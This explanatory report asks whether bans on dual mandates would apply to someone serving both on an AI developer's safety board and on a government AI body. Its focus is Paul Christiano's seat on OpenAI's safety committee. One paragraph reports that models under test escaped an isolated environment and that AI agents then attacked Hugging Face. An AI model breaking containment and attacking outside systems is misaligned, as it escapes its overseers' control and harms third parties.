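# Sitting on both an AI developer's safety board and a government AI advisory panel: would bans on dual mandates apply?

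## What are the two roles, and who has held both?

A person has a dual mandate when they hold two public offices, usually elected ones, at the same time. Many countries forbid at least some forms of this. Canada does not let senators sit in the House of Commons, and Australia bars members of state parliaments from sitting in the federal one. The usual reasons are that a person with two demanding jobs may do neither properly, and that a person who serves two bodies may have to let one of them down when they disagree.

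A similar-looking arrangement has appeared in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have boards, committees or trusts that oversee their safety decisions. Governments also appoint outside experts to advise them on AI, and few people know the subject well. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on testing AI models for the US government, joined the safety committee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, he was still a government adviser at the time. Nobody elected him to either position, and one of the two bodies is private, so it isn't obvious that a rule written for senators is relevant. That depends largely on what the two roles involve and how much power each carries.

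### What a safety board does

A safety board oversees a developer's safety decisions, such as whether a new model is ready for release or what to do after an accident. Some boards can only advise, while others can stop a product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could at first only advise, but it can now stop a release.

OpenAI's directors created the committee in May 2024, initially to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five of OpenAI's technical leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of security, were also members, so at least six members worked for the company whose safety processes they were reviewing. When Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024, OpenAI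 (2024) still described the committee's job as making recommendations.

The papers from OpenAI's corporate restructuring show the committee's present powers most clearly. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose duties include supervising charities, reviewed the plan and secured commitments before agreeing not to object.

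The committee's strongest power is in paragraph 11 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The committee can order the company to take safety precautions, and can even stop a model from coming out when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds are the levels of risk that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model can be released.

Paragraph 9 adds a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum also says the committee's chair, currently Kolter, must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the company, although the chair can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI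 recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. Under both, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, quotes that testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance and calls it encouraging. The group is less happy that all the members are part-time directors and that it found no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI has also not published its definition of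 "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell what the approval right covers.

The missing definition matters because serious problems can start well before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain, around 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) then took part in attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A power to halt releases does little about an accident during testing. The approval right might cover testing decisions, depending on the contract's wording. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about similar earlier failures. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

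Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect members of the company's board. The trustees influence any particular model through the directors they choose. Seats on the trust and on OpenAI's committee both count as safety-board roles here, but a rule that treated them alike would ignore the difference between choosing directors and being able to stop a launch.

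### What a government advisory panel does

A government advisory panel is a group of people appointed to study a question and advise a government or an international organisation, which can act on the advice or ignore it. In the United States, the best-known general example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. President Trump has commissioned the council to report on AI risks, according to a White House statement in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

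A regulator can make rules that companies must follow. The same article gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose officials crash cars into walls, publish the data, and then set national standards for manufacturers. An advisory panel might recommend such a standard, but it could not impose one.

The US government's AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It has changed its name twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. This report uses "CAISI" for all three periods because that was the centre's name when Christiano joined OpenAI's committee.

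NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the centre's tasks. Staff test AI systems for capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign systems, represent US interests abroad, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards. Their agreements with developers are voluntary too. None of the listed tasks lets the centre block a model or fine a company, so it is not a regulator. It is not an advisory panel either, because its staff do the testing themselves rather than meeting to write advice.

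CAISI's work nevertheless bears closely on the decisions a safety board makes. In a letter about California's AI rules, OpenAI (2025) reported a formal commitment to work with CAISI on evaluating frontier models' national-security capabilities. If CAISI found that a new OpenAI model was alarmingly good at designing pathogens, the Safety and Security Committee would be one of the bodies deciding how to respond. Someone who served in both organisations could test the model for the government and then oversee it for the company. A member of a general science council would not ordinarily have that kind of contact with one company's products.

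ABC News put the centre's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, without naming them. By November, two former officials were saying that the government had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. These changes make it harder to tell what post anyone at the centre holds, including Christiano.

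### The Christiano case

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He is known for early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. On 16 April 2024, Axios (2024) reported his move into government as head of AI safety at what was then the AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* described the job as designing and running tests of frontier models for capabilities of national security concern, and advising on how developers could reduce the risks.

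Christiano had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before that, and gave up the seat when he joined the government, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). The two roles therefore did not overlap in 2024.

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He would also attend meetings of the for-profit company's board as a non-voting observer. The Foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI and promised in a footnote that in this capacity he would "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Recusal means standing aside from particular matters while keeping the post.

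Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* describes Christiano as joining both boards as a director. The Foundation's own description is the better authority, and the difference matters because a vote on the company's board would have given him duties to the company itself. A seat on the Foundation's board alone also fits the 2025 commitments. Delaware required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, have no seat on the company's board. Until September, Kolter was the only such director. California's memorandum is worded slightly differently and calls for one more "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, that might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not.

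In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk considerably if it rose to the occasion. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. The statement does not mention the government post. According to the Financial News account, some observers suspected that OpenAI was trying to influence regulation.

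The recusal covers evaluations of every developer's models, so Christiano would not be testing the products of OpenAI's competitors for the government while helping to oversee OpenAI. (Financial News described a narrower recusal, from government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations.) Evaluations are most of what CAISI does, and a person under this recusal could not do the job that Christiano took in 2024. That presumably leaves work on guidelines, standards and ways to reduce risk. But the footnote doesn't make clear whether a security guideline for all frontier developers, which would apply to OpenAI without being about it, would count as an "OpenAI-related" matter.

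Christiano's promise to stand aside also covers only his role as a government adviser. The Foundation announced no matching promise for the committee, which might well discuss CAISI's test results or a guideline that Christiano had helped to write. The footnote does not address whether the arrangement satisfies federal conflict-of-interest law.

Accounts from that week conflict on whether Christiano was still at CAISI when the appointment took effect. The OpenAI Foundation described his role there in the present tense. Axios wrote that he "served as" an adviser there, which suggests that the job was over. Financial News reported that he was leaving CAISI but staying on as a senior technical adviser at a government safety office in the Commerce Department, which sounds a lot like CAISI itself. Most likely, he had left the job as head of AI safety and kept an advisory one. The Foundation had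 the most reason to get this right, and a promise of future recusal would make little sense if he had already left CAISI.

There is less evidence from after September. In a podcast introduction on 16 November, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, described Christiano's government work in the past tense. But Patel was referring to his old job as head of AI safety, so this does not rule out a continuing advisory role. Patel also loosely called him the head of the whole institute, which had a different director. The next day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, identified him by his seats on the Foundation's board and its safety committee. It therefore seems that, as of early December 2026, Christiano holds the OpenAI seats and very probably held the CAISI post alongside them in September, but whether he still holds that post is unsettled.

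On the podcast, Christiano argued that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. A listener who knew about his government post could also have wondered whether he was speaking for the government.

### People who sat on a board and a panel

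Christiano's case is the best known. It is close to the one in this report's title but not an exact match, because he advised an agency and did not sit on a government advisory panel. Some people have held both roles, but their cases have attracted less attention.

Sam Altman is the most literal example of someone who has held both roles. He joined OpenAI's safety committee in May 2024, when he already had a seat on the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a panel that the US Department of Homeland Security had announced the month before. The overlap lasted until he left the committee in September 2024. It would be odd to call him an independent expert in either role, because he was OpenAI's chief executive, and chief executives generally join such panels to speak for their industry.

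Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former head of the Gates Foundation, is a better match for the outside expert people tend to have in mind. She joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 while serving on President Biden's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and the two roles seem to have overlapped until the administration ended in January 2025. However, the council dealt with science in general, and OpenAI did not list her as a member of its safety committee in May 2024 or that August. As a director, she would still have received the committee's recommendations, since it reported to the full board in those months.

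Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was the first of the three to hold both roles. He joined the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, in 2016. He was on OpenAI's board by early 2019 and left it in March 2023. He held both seats in at least 2019, when the Pentagon panel recommended ethical principles for military AI. OpenAI had no safety committee then, and its directors handled safety along with their other duties. A ban limited to designated safety bodies would not have applied to Hoffman or Desmond-Hellmann, and would have applied to Altman for about four months.

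## What do bans on dual mandates forbid, and why were they adopted?

Canada and Australia each have two bans. One stops a person from sitting in both houses of the federal parliament, and the other keeps provincial or state legislators out of that parliament. The bans come from different laws, and small differences in wording determine whom they cover. In some cases, the wording also determines whether a ban treats appointed members differently from elected ones.

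### The Canadian bans

Section 39 of Canada's Constitution Act 1867, as published in the Department of Justice Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*, bars senators from being elected to the House of Commons and from sitting or voting there. It has no exceptions, and nobody has to show that the two seats would conflict in a particular case. A senator who wants to be an MP has to give up the Senate seat before the election.

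Section 65(c) of the *Canada Elections Act* (2000), an ordinary statute, bars members of a provincial legislative assembly from being candidates for the House of Commons. They have to resign before they run, so they may end up with no seat in either legislature.

Canada did not have this second ban at first. Nova Scotia and New Brunswick forbade dual mandates from the beginning, but the premiers of Ontario and Quebec both sat in the first House of Commons while running their provinces. On 28 April 1869, David Mills, an opposition member from Ontario, asked the House to exclude all provincial legislators. Opponents moved to postpone the bill for six months, a standard way of defeating a bill, and won by 82 votes to 57 (*Independence of Parliament*, House of Commons Debates).

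Mills's side still got its ban soon afterwards. Ontario abolished double mandates in 1872, Manitoba and the federal Parliament in 1873, and Quebec in 1874, although Quebec's legislature had earlier voted twice to keep them.

Many pairs of public offices fall outside these bans. Chak Au, for example, stayed on the city council of Richmond, British Columbia, after winning a federal seat in 2025. The rules for people who hold one elected office and want another vary enough between jurisdictions that Webb's *Changing House* sets them out separately for each.

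### The Australian bans

Section 43 of the Australian Constitution closely resembles Canada's section 39. It makes a member of either federal house "incapable of being chosen or of sitting" as a member of the other, according to the text on the Parliamentary Education Office's site. A senator must therefore resign before standing for the House of Representatives.

Section 164 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918 keeps members of state parliaments out of the federal parliament, as Anne Twomey explains in *Office of profit under the Crown*. Anyone who belongs to a state parliament, or to the legislative assembly of the Northern Territory or the Australian Capital Territory, at the hour of nomination cannot be nominated for either federal house. The Parliament of Australia's *Qualifications and disqualifications* also lists this rule under the Electoral Act, separately from the constitutional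 ones. Nothing in the Constitution excludes members of state parliaments. Section 43 doesn't mention state parliaments, and the bar on offices of profit, meaning paid posts under the Crown, doesn't apply because a seat in a parliament is a legislative office and so is not "under the Crown".

The framers of the Constitution deliberately left out the state ban, which an 1891 draft had included. According to Twomey, critics argued that it would discourage the colonies' best leaders from entering the new federal parliament, and that the parliaments could make their own rules later. Delegates removed the clauses in 1897 and voted down attempts to restore them. Edmund Barton, later Australia's first prime minister, thought a person should not sit in both parliaments but eventually agreed that the ban belonged in ordinary law.

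For a short time, then, the law mostly allowed people to sit in both a state and the federal parliament. In July 1900 the British Attorney General, Robert Finlay, told the House of Commons that, as far as he knew, only South Australia had legislated against it, and that members of the other colonies' parliaments could sit in the federal one if elected (Hansard 1900). New South Wales passed a ban that year. The first federal ban, in 1902, required candidates to have been out of state parliament for at least 14 days.

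In 1905 the premier of New South Wales proposed that the state and the Commonwealth each relax their rules on candidates from the other's parliament, but the Commonwealth refused. The Parliament of Australia's *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1921* (1921) later extended the ban to people who had resigned from a state parliament in name only, because they could return to it without a poll if they lost the federal election.

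### More recent bans

Four later bans cover different pairs of offices.

| Place | What the ban forbids | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Sitting in the European Parliament and in a member state's national legislature | The 2004 European elections in most countries, with later dates for Ireland (2007) and the UK (2009), under a 2002 decision |
| New South Wales | Sitting in the state parliament while serving on a local council, including as mayor | 2012 |
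| Northern Ireland | Sitting in the Northern Ireland Assembly and in either the UK House of Commons or the Irish Dáil | The 2016 Assembly election, under a 2014 Act |
| France | Sitting in the national parliament while running a local government, for example as mayor | 2017 |

All of these bans concern seats in a legislature or posts in local government. The reasons behind them vary a good deal more.

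### Overload and divided loyalty

In the Canadian debate of 1869, the complaint about overload was largely about scheduling. Mills said that Parliament was meeting at an inconvenient time of year, in large part because some members also sat in provincial legislatures. Another member, D. A. McDonald, explained that the same season suited Parliament and the provincial legislatures, but they could not meet at the same time while leading politicians had to attend both. Members with two seats therefore inconvenienced colleagues who had only one.

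Dual mandates were also hard on the members who held them. Edward Blake sat for West Durham in the federal Parliament and for South Bruce in Ontario's legislature. According to John A. Macdonald, the prime minister, Blake had told the voters of West Durham that serving in both places was almost ruinous and had asked them to release him, but they refused. Macdonald told this story to argue against the ban, since the voters evidently thought part of Blake's time was worth having, but it is also decent evidence that the workload was a problem.

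Supporters of a ban also raised overload in the debate over the European Parliament. Before its first direct elections in 1979, they complained that members who also sat in national parliaments often missed one assembly because they were at the other. Opponents of a ban thought that shared members helped the assemblies communicate. The opponents won at first, and a 1976 law expressly allowed dual mandates. Critics in France also complained about absenteeism. After the 2012 election, 438 of the 577 members of the French National Assembly held a second office.

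The argument from divided loyalty concerns how double members act when they attend. Mills compared a double member to a "partner in two firms", where one firm could gain only at the other's expense. If the federal Parliament took over a provincial power, a double member would have little reason to object, having a share in the power gained. Mills feared that federal interests would usually win.

Barton made a more general version of the argument at the Australian convention of 1897, quoting the biblical line that no one can serve two masters. As Twomey recounts, Barton thought a double member might favour the state and neglect the Commonwealth, or do the reverse. One of the two would probably suffer, though it was hard to predict which.

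Among the Canadian opponents, Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau, the premier of Quebec and himself a double member, replied that the same people elected both legislatures, so it wasn't clear whose interests a double member would betray. This is a good answer to the worry about voters, but it doesn't really deal with Mills's point, because two legislatures can fight over which of them controls a subject even when the same people elected both.

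Mills also explained that the bill exempted municipal councillors because councils dealt with matters too remote from national politics to become rivals of Parliament. So even the ban's main advocate did not think that holding two public offices was wrong in itself. It was a problem only if the two bodies could have conflicting aims on the same question. That test is helpful for newer pairs of roles, and it would allow many combinations that look suspicious at first glance.

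Some politicians wanted the shared loyalty that Barton had treated as a danger. In the 1970s, some Danish Social Democrats who were sceptical of European integration wanted to make the dual mandate compulsory because they hoped Danish members of the European Parliament would express the same views as the national legislature.

### Checks and concentrated power

Another reason to bar dual mandates is that some bodies exist partly to restrain others. Alexander Mackenzie, who supported Mills's bill, reminded the House that Parliament was supposed to exercise certain powers over the provincial assemblies. He asked who would be left to exercise that control if every member of the Ontario and Quebec assemblies also had a federal seat.

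Mills also worried about the Governor General's power to disallow provincial laws, but for nearly the opposite reason. He expected politicians who had lost a vote in their province to use their influence in Ottawa to get the law disallowed. A politician on both sides of this check could make it too weak, as Mackenzie argued, or abuse it, as Mills expected.

This is probably also the best reason for the bans on sitting in both federal houses, although neither section 39 nor section 43 gives a reason. A second chamber reviews bills from the first, so anyone who voted in both would be reviewing their own decisions. Overload explains these two bans less well, since a single parliament could in principle schedule its houses to suit shared members. Divided loyalty may play some part, though senators and MPs serve the same country.

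The New South Wales ban fits the checking argument too, because the state parliament makes the laws that govern local councils. But it also seems to have been aimed at one person, Clover Moore, who had been both Lord Mayor of Sydney and an independent member of the state parliament since 2004. The media called the proposal the "Get Clover bill". Moore gave up the state seat in September 2012.

The last main reason is concentration of power. In 1869 the opposition's biggest grievance was that Macdonald's federal government seemed to control the governments of Ontario and Quebec through politicians who sat in both the federal and provincial legislatures. Antoine-Aimé Dorion, a member from Quebec, counted eight ministers and eight other members with double seats across the two provinces. He argued that ministers who wanted a second seat were almost certain to get one, which gave the most powerful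 people an easy way to gain more power.

These speakers had just lost an election to the coalition they were describing, so their account deserves some skepticism. Macdonald made the same point and called the bill a product of their discontent. But the complaint was not purely partisan. A Mr Pope, who voted to shelve the bill, still thought it absurd that ministers could sit in both houses and draw more public money than they should. He said he would support any measure that stopped federal cabinet ministers from joining provincial governments.

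Concern about concentrated power explains the French ban especially well. French mayors who sat in the national parliament could use the position to win money for their towns and make useful friends, and critics associated the practice with cronyism. The same concern appears to apply to Northern Ireland, where Ian Paisley and John Hume at one point each held seats in the Assembly, the House of Commons and the European Parliament. A 2009 report recommended a ban on double-jobbing there, but it also acknowledged that decades of political violence had discouraged people from standing for office, which was an unusual excuse for the practice. By 2011 all the major parties accepted in principle that it should end.

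### The case for leaving it to voters

Opponents defeated Mills's bill in 1869 by arguing that voters should be free to choose whomever they liked. George-Étienne Cartier, a senior minister, said the bill would take a right away from the people Mills claimed to defend. Macdonald argued that existing rules on the independence of Parliament limited the Crown's power to influence members by giving them jobs, whereas a ban on double mandates would limit the public. Several members who disliked double mandates voted against the bill for this reason and expected elections to solve the problem.

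Supporters answered that Parliament already restricted voters' choice, for example by barring judges from the Commons, however popular they were. One supporter, Lucius Huntington, mocked the idea that the country would run short of able politicians. He said that if a flood drowned every member of the House, Canada could find replacements who were just as good.

The argument about voters is much weaker when nobody elected the person. If a law had stopped Paul Christiano from joining OpenAI's safety committee while advising CAISI, it would have overridden the choices of a foundation's board and a government agency, but not those of voters. The board's and agency's choices may still deserve some respect, particularly if few people can do the work, and Huntington's confidence about replacements may be less justified for AI safety researchers than it was for Victorian legislators. Still, on this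 point a ban is easier to justify for appointed roles than for elected ones.

### Bans that cover appointed people

The Governor General appoints Canadian senators, filling a vacancy by summoning a qualified person under section 32 of the 1867 Act, which *The Constitution of Canada* reproduces. Section 39 therefore applies to people in an unelected role, so Christiano's appointment cannot by itself explain why a ban on dual mandates would not cover him.

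Senators are appointed, but they represent places, which makes them a little more like elected politicians. Each must live in the province they represent. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *The Constitutionality of Suspending Senators* (2013) describes the doubts over whether Mike Duffy, who sat for Prince Edward Island, and Pamela Wallin, who sat for Saskatchewan, met this requirement, since both had long lived in Ontario.

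*Senate*, in the House of Commons Debates, records that in 1872 Mills proposed giving each province the power to appoint the senators who represented it. He objected to who did the appointing, presumably because appointees can feel loyal to whoever chose them, so appointment does not remove the problem of divided loyalty and may simply change its source.

Section 39 covers one appointed seat and one elected seat. A New Brunswick law went further, because it could apply to a person whom no voter had chosen for either position. The New Brunswick General Assembly passed *An Act relating to Members of the House of Assembly* on 17 June 1867, two weeks before the province joined Canada. The Act prevented anyone in the Canadian Senate from being appointed to the Legislative Council, the province's unelected upper house. A councillor who accepted a Senate seat lost the provincial one.

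The federal Parliament was more hesitant about senators. An earlier version of Mills's bill would have stopped provincial legislators from becoming senators, but Cartier objected that the constitution contained no such disqualification, and Mills had dropped the clause by 1869. That left provinces like New Brunswick to prevent people from holding both offices.

Australia's federal ban treats appointed people differently from elected ones, apparently because of an accident of drafting. Section 164 applies when a candidate is nominated for election, but when a senator leaves early, the state parliament can appoint a replacement without an election. Twomey, citing the Senate's practice manual, notes that no federal law prevents the state parliament from appointing one of its own sitting members. Some state laws close this gap. South Australia's, for example, forbids any member of the federal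 parliament to be a member of the state parliament, whether that person was elected or appointed.

An appointed senator and an appointed legislative councillor could also vote on legislation, which neither of Christiano's roles allows him to do. This difference, much more than the lack of an election, makes section 39 hard to extend to a case like his.

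## Would any existing ban on incompatible offices cover both roles?

Existing bans probably wouldn't cover both roles. Some extend far beyond parliament, to police officers, auditors and unpaid members of local committees, but they generally apply only to a person who holds two public offices, meaning positions that a law creates and that carry some of the state's power. A seat on a company's safety board is not a public office, and a seat on a purely advisory panel usually isn't either.

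### The common-law doctrine

The common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, forbids a person to hold two public offices whose duties clash. California put this rule into a statute in 2005, as section 1099 of its Government Code. Legislators said they did not intend to widen or narrow the rule, so how officials apply the statute is also a good guide to the common-law rule.

A San Diego case shows how much the doctrine can cover. *Opinion No. 23-302* (Bonta and Kentfield, 2023), written for the state attorney general's office, concluded that section 1099 barred a public member of the city's audit committee from also sitting on two oversight committees at SANDAG, the regional transport planning agency, but allowed another public member to work as the local transit system's internal auditor.

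The first question is whether each position is a public office. In California, a position is a public office if a law creates or authorises it, its tenure is continuing and not temporary, and its holder performs a public function that uses some of the state's sovereign powers. Those powers include disposing of public property and committing the government to spend money. The position doesn't have to be paid, so a fire chief who gave up the salary would still hold an office.

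All three committee seats met the test. The internal auditor's job did not, because no law created it, senior managers could abolish it, and the auditor carried out plans others had approved. The job was ordinary employment, which section 1099 exempts.

In California, two public offices are incompatible if one can audit, supervise or overrule the other, if their duties or loyalties might significantly clash, or if public policy makes the combination improper. One potential clash is enough, even if it has never happened. The California Supreme Court explained in *People ex rel. Chapman v. Rapsey* (1940) that the problem is a conflict of interest, not the physical impossibility of doing both jobs.

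In San Diego, the two roles clashed because the city's committee and a SANDAG committee could both end up overseeing an audit of the same transport money. If one found nothing wrong and the other then found misconduct, the first would look bad, so a shared member would have a reason to steer both towards the same answer. The member's colleagues might also soften a finding that would embarrass him or her. One commenter objected that both committees wanted honest spending. Bonta and Kentfield replied that each committee still had ties to its parent body, and that the city's interests and the region's could diverge.

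An officeholder cannot avoid the ban through recusal, that is, by declining to perform one of the clashing roles, because the doctrine is meant to ensure that nobody has to make that choice. OpenAI's arrangement with Christiano depends on recusal, so it would not exempt him if the doctrine applied. The two bodies can't waive the ban either. *Are you Compatible?*, a note by the law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen, describes a 2019 case in which a California appeals court stopped Albert Robles from being both a city's mayor and a director of the water district that included the city. The court held that neither agency could make the offices compatible by passing a resolution.

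A person who accepts a second, incompatible office automatically forfeits the first, even if the first is more important. The body that made the second appointment has not broken the law and faces no sanction.

### How the rules treat advisory bodies

*Government Code section 1099*, as published on Public.Law, does not apply to "a governmental body that has only advisory powers". For example, members of the California Senior Legislature do not hold public offices, because it proposes model laws that the state legislature can ignore.

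A body can fall outside the exemption even if its name calls it advisory. A commenter argued that the exemption covered SANDAG's Audit Policy Advisory Committee because of its name. But the committee approves the yearly audit plan and can veto the removal of the agency's performance auditor. Bonta and Kentfield decided that these powers took it outside the exemption, even though many of its other duties are to make recommendations.

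Florida's rule is stricter. Article II, section 5(a), of the state constitution forbids a person to hold more than one state, county or municipal office, whether or not the duties clash. The Florida Attorney General's *Dual Officeholding* explains that the ban covers appointed as well as elected officers. The ban exempts a "statutory body having only advisory powers", but the attorney general's office reads "only" literally, so a body that is mostly advisory is not exempt.

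In 1941 the Florida Supreme Court went further, under similar wording in the state's previous constitution. It held that members of the State Planning Board were officers, even though the board could only advise, because they served fixed terms, performed statutory duties, and could spend public money at their discretion. On that reasoning, an AI panel with its own research budget might count as an office in Florida even if nobody had to follow its advice. A state park advisory council whose members were unpaid and could not spend public money was exempt.

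These state rules mainly concern state and local posts, while CAISI is federal. The US Constitution has two relevant clauses. The Incompatibility Clause bars anyone who holds an "Office under the United States" from sitting in Congress. The Emoluments Clause bars anyone who holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" from accepting gifts, pay or posts from foreign states without Congress's consent. Much of the guidance on what counts as an office comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law.

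In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the Emoluments Clause to a Member of the President's Council* (2005), the government's lawyers concluded that 18 outsiders who advised the president on bioethics held no office, because their council had no power to carry out its recommendations. This was true even though the members took an oath, served two-year terms and received $250 for each day of work. The same reasoning presumably applied to Sue Desmond-Hellmann's seat on President Biden's science council.

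The lawyers relied on a long line of precedents, including a 1935 case about Fiorello LaGuardia, the mayor of New York. LaGuardia had joined a federal advisory committee, and the city's charter prohibited certain officials from accepting a federal office. If the committee seat was an office, he had forfeited the mayoralty. The court held that it was not an office, because a right to make recommendations is only a right to advise.

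A later opinion, *Special Government Employee Serving as Paid Consultant to Saudi Company* (2016), fits Christiano's post better. In it, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a part-time expert at the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, did not hold an office. The expert helped Middle Eastern countries reform their commercial laws and wanted a paid consulting job with a Saudi energy body. The department had hired the expert for a renewable one-year term at an hourly rate, and assignments generally lasted from an hour to several days. The expert did not make federal policy, supervise federal employees or see classified material.

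If Christiano's terms were similar, he held no office either. A senior adviser at an AI testing centre might well see classified material, but that alone would probably not make the role an office. Authority over policy or staff would matter more. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the Emoluments Clause to a Member of the Federal Bureau* (2007) concluded that members of an FBI advisory board held no office, even though they had access to classified material.

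One awkward precedent is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of Emoluments Clause to Part-Time Consultant for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986), which concluded that a part-time consultant did hold a position of profit or trust. Part of the reason was that the commission considered renewing the consultant's contract essential to its mission. CAISI could say the same about many experts on frontier models, since there are few of them. In 1993, government lawyers also decided that outside members of the Administrative Conference, which recommends improvements to federal procedures, held offices of profit or trust, but the Office of Legal Counsel (2010) reversed that view.

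Even if Christiano held a federal office, neither clause would have kept him off OpenAI's committee, because OpenAI is not a foreign state and its committee is not part of Congress.

### Australia's office-of-profit rule

Section 44(iv) of the Australian Constitution disqualifies anyone who holds an "office of profit under the Crown" from standing for or sitting in the federal parliament. The holder need not exercise any sovereign power, so the rule covers many jobs that would not be public offices in California.

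The rule descends from the English Act of Settlement of 1701, which was meant to stop the Crown from buying votes in the House of Commons with paid posts. William Anson, a Victorian constitutional scholar, described a reform of the royal household that failed because the man who turned the spit in the king's kitchen was a member of Parliament. The High Court of Australia's *Re Lambie* (2018) quotes Anson's account and treats reducing government influence over parliament as the rule's main purpose.

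*Sykes v Cleary* (1992) shows how far the rule can reach. Phil Cleary, a schoolteacher in the state of Victoria, won a by-election for a federal seat, and another candidate, Ian Sykes, challenged the result. Cleary had taken unpaid leave to campaign and resigned after learning the result but before it was officially declared. The High Court of Australia held, by six to one, that he was disqualified because his permanent teaching job was an office of profit under the Crown, and that the election was void.

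The majority accepted that a teacher was not the typical public servant the rule was aimed at, but thought the reasons for it still applied. A public servant could not properly do both jobs and might defer to the minister in charge, and taking part in party politics would damage the neutrality of the public service. It made no difference that Cleary worked for a state rather than the federal government. His being on leave did not matter either, because he still held the post. Justice Deane, who dissented, worried that the rule would discourage public servants, then more than one in ten Australian workers, from standing for election.

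*Re Lambie* reached the opposite result. Steven Martin, the mayor of Devonport in Tasmania, was in line for a Senate seat after the court found that Jacqui Lambie's place was vacant. He received a substantial allowance as mayor, and everyone agreed that the mayoralty was an office of profit, but they disputed whether it was "under" the Crown.

The High Court asked whether the executive government had effective control over whether Martin continued to hold or profit from the office. Tasmania's local government law did not give the state that much control, so Martin could become a senator. Twomey notes that a councillor elsewhere could be disqualified if the law there gave the government more power over removal or pay.

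A seat on a government panel is riskier for an Australian politician than a mayor's job. According to Twomey, an office is under the Crown if the executive appoints its holder at will, even if it cannot dismiss or direct that person afterwards. Part-time work can count too. In 2017 nobody disputed that Ms Hughes, a part-time member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had held an office of profit.

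The British Parliament, from which Australia took the rule, applied it to some very minor posts. Arthur Jenkins lost his seat in the 1940s for chairing an appeals board at a weapons factory, although he had refused the small fee. Charles Howell was disqualified in 1955 for serving on national insurance panels. Parliament passed special laws to restore both men's seats.

These bodies did more than give advice, so they are not perfect matches for an AI panel. But section 44(iv) contains no exemption for advisory bodies. A paid panel seat appointed by a minister would probably be an office of profit. It would not be one if members received only their actual expenses, because reimbursement does not count as profit.

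### Applying the test to the AI case

Three questions decide whether a ban on incompatible offices covers someone with both AI roles.

1. Is the safety board seat a public office?
2. Is the government panel seat a public office?
3. Does a law forbid that pair of offices, or do their duties clash?

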